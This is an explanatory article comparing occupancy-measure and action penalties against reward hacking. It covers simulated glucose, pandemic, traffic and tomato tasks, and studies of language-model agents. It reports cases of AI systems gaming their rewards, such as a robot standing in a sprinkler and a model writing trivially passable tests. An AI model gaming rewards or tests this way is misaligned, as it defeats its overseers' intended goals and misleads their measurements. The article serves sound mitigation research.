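The same thing happens in an FDA-approved simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses based on a patient's blood glucose. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the base policy with one that tends to give slightly lower doses. At any moment the two dose distributions are similar, so the action distance is small. But glucose depends on all the recent doses, so the small shortfalls add up, and typical glucose levels under the second policy are far outside the healthy range. A distance between the visited states reflects this directly, because the glucose level is part of the state.

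### Four simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in this simulator, the traffic task and two others. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the lockdown level for a simulated population, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the tomato gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

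Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) estimates the ratio d^π/d^b with a discriminator network and subtracts a multiple of it from the proxy reward at each step. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 5.86 |
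| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 2.35 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on state occupancy | −54.7 | −10.68 | −2.18 | 9.07 |
| Chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | 8.54 |

Penalising differences from the base policy in state-action occupancy worked better than penalising differences in actions in all four tasks. In the tomato task, the occupancy penalty did better than training on the true reward. In the glucose task, it achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the action penalty achieved none. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11 per cent. Both penalties worked well in the traffic task, probably because a driver who stops permanently on a ramp also chooses actions that the base policy rarely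 chooses.

In the pandemic task, no action-penalty weight in the tested range both stopped the hacking and left room to improve. All but one of the four smallest weights gave true rewards between −17.6 and −36.2, and the larger weights gave between −12.3 and −12.5, about the same as the base policy.

In traffic, state occupancy alone did worse than actions, at −2.18 against −1.29. The theorem covers state-only occupancy when the rewards don't depend on the action, which may not hold here because Liu and colleagues list acceleration as part of the traffic reward. The weights tested may also have been too far apart. The next smaller weight gave −42.24, and a good value could lie between the two. With KL in place of chi-squared, state occupancy reached −1.34, though some seeds failed badly.

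Chi-squared generally did at least as well as KL. If the new policy visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as the base policy does, the KL penalty on that pair grows with log 100 = 4.6, while the chi-squared penalty grows with 100. At 1,000 times as often, the figures are 6.9 and 1,000. Chi-squared therefore puts a much larger penalty on behaviour that the base policy almost never shows, which is where the proxy is least reliable.

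### Finding the weight without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best weight for each penalty. Someone who needs this protection doesn't have the true reward, so their results may be worse than those in the table.

The theorem suggests weighting the penalty by the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy times √(1 − r²), which is at most 0.05 for glucose. At a weight of 0.05, the state-action penalty gave a median of −113.3, far worse than the base policy, compared with −47.5 at 0.01. If training had maximised the penalised reward exactly, then by the theorem the policy trained at 0.05 would have done at least as well as the base policy. So either the discriminator's estimate of the divergence was wrong or training did not reach the optimum.

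Liu and colleagues ran ORPO again and found a related fault. The original method gives the discriminator only a few updates per round, so it underestimates how unusual some behaviour is, and the policy drifts into pairs that the base policy never visits. They trained the discriminator more thoroughly, and also tested their own method, which maximises the worst-case bound:

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic | Tomatoes |
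|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −79.7 | −12.01 | −1,004 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −49.7 | −12.84 | −666 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, discriminator trained longer | −48.3 | −11.06 | −799 | 7.96 |
| Worst-case method | −48.2 | −11.01 | −750 | 8.24 |

ORPO again did well in three tasks, but in the pandemic task its true reward ended below the base policy's, which counts as reward hacking. Training the discriminator for longer fixed this. In the traffic and tomato tasks, the longer training reduced the time spent in unfamiliar pairs but also lowered the true reward. Some of ORPO's success in those two tasks may therefore have come from behaviour that an accurate penalty would have discouraged.

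The tomato results are less stable than either table suggests. Liu and colleagues used the theorem's formula to set ORPO's weight for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. The weights fell from 0.050 to 0.021, and the true reward stayed between 0.11 and 0.84. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported true rewards of 7.99 at a weight of 0.05 and 8.61 at 0.025. Liu and colleagues conclude that ORPO needs a wider search over weights, but this doesn't explain why the two studies got such different results with nearly the same weights.

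Their own method needs a value for r, which is also unknown. They chose the value with the best worst-case return, a choice that doesn't require knowing the true reward. The value of r mattered in the tomato task, where the true reward was 8.24 with r set to 0.4 but only 0.16 with r set to 0.7.

### One reply or many steps

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence are the same whether we compare the policies' actions or their occupancies. The prompt comes from a dataset, so both policies face the same prompts. The occupancy of a prompt and a reply is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the reply given that prompt. When we divide one policy's occupancy by the other's, the prompt's probability cancels and leaves the ratio of the action probabilities.

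Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar equality for KL when each token counts as a separate action. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each token. This holds because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial reply, so the probability of a partial reply is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Chi-squared doesn't add up this way because it uses probability ratios without taking their logarithm, and those ratios multiply. If two successive tokens are each twice as likely under the new policy, the pair is four times as likely.

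For single replies, the only remaining choice is which divergence to use. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best penalty weight for each, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL reached 16.81. Chi-squared was also more reliable. All five chi-squared runs won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons with the base model's replies, while one KL run won only 12 per cent.

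A KL penalty doesn't always help, even with single replies. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to score well with a language-model judge, using four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. Some recent training recipes leave out the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

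When an agent holds a conversation or uses tools, the situations it faces depend on its earlier choices. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that the occupancy distance builds up over turns as it does over single steps, with each turn adding at most the difference between the two policies' actions at that turn. If the base policy never takes a certain shortcut and the new policy takes it with probability 0.05 at each turn, the average action distance is 0.05, but after ten turns about 40 per cent of the new policy's histories contain the shortcut.

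How much the two penalties differ depends on what we count as the state. If the state is the complete history, the equality for KL holds even when users and tools respond unpredictably, because their responses have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel. But if the state is the set of files on a computer, and an agent can edit two files in either order, a penalty on actions applies when the agent changes the order, while an occupancy penalty on the finished files doesn't. The penalties also differ if we average the action divergence over turns instead of summing it.

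### Tests on language-model agents

Experiments confirm that agents exploit rewards over several steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a two-step programming task in which it wrote tests and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass, which earned it a high return that neither step would have earned alone.

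They shorten the horizon instead of penalising distance, training each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The resulting agent scored lower on the measured reward but higher on good tests it hadn't seen. Shorter horizons remove the incentive to prepare a hack in advance, but they don't stop the agent from taking a single bad action that earns a high reward. They also prevent it from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

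*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot over whole conversations with simulated users. The chatbot still exploited the reward model, using some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) constrained a language agent's occupancy instead of its actions, on the grounds that small errors compound over a conversation. But its method was designed to learn from preferred examples, not to resist a flawed reward. None of these studies tests whether an action penalty or an occupancy penalty better prevents reward hacking in the same language-model agent, so for such agents the case for occupancy rests on the theorems and the simulated control tasks.

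### When no weight works

An occupancy penalty can also fail because the desired behaviour is far from the base policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four safety gridworlds. In each one they trained a base policy in a version with the hack removed, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and a desired policy on the true reward. They then scored each policy by its observed return minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the base policy, and checked whether any positive λ would rank the desired policy above the other two.

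The weight λ on divergence from the base policy must be small enough for the desired policy to beat the base policy, and large enough for the desired policy to beat the hacking policy. Suppose the observed returns are 5 for the base policy, 8 for the desired policy and 20 for the hacking policy, and the desired policy is at divergence 1 from the base. Then λ must be below 3 for the desired policy to beat the base. If the hacking policy is at divergence 3, λ must also be above 12/2 = 6, so no weight works. If the hacking policy is at divergence 9, λ must be above 12/8 = 1.5, so any weight between 1.5 and 3 works.

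The table gives the percentage of ten seeds in which a suitable weight existed. The "soft" policies choose each action with a probability that rises with that action's estimated value. The "greedy" policies take the best action, except for a 5 per cent chance of a random move.

| Policies and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
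| Soft, root of chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, root of chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In tomato watering, KL failed in every seed. Chi-squared also failed in every seed with soft policies, but it succeeded in three of ten seeds with greedy policies. Even then, the weight that works might differ across those three seeds.

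This need not contradict the success that Laidlaw and colleagues report in their own tomato gridworld, where chi-squared raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. The main difference between the experiments is the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then replaced 10 per cent of its actions with random ones. The desired policy was therefore the base policy without its random mistakes, and a policy that exploits the sprinkler was far from both. Opryshko and colleagues used a base policy trained only in the safe version, so the desired policy was probably further from it.

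The tests also measure different things. Laidlaw and colleagues optimised a policy with the penalty and counted any improvement on the base as a success. Opryshko and colleagues ranked three fixed policies and required the desired one to come first. If no penalty weight puts it first, training with the penalty might still find a fourth policy that improves on the base without hacking. If some weight does put it first, training might still find a fourth policy that scores higher than all three and hacks the reward.

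Estimation error may also matter. Opryshko and colleagues estimated the occupancy measures from 1,000 runs per policy, and a garden whose tomatoes dry at random has very many states. If the desired policy reaches states that happen to be missing from the base policy's runs, it will look further away than it is. A discriminator network can reduce this problem by treating similar states alike, but this can also hide states that really are new.

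Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no base policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent forecasts how its policy would develop with and without that experience, and discards it if including it lowers the return the agent currently predicts. This matched training on the true reward in all four gridworlds, but the agent first needed experience free of reward hacking. In tomato watering, it also needed an environment model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.
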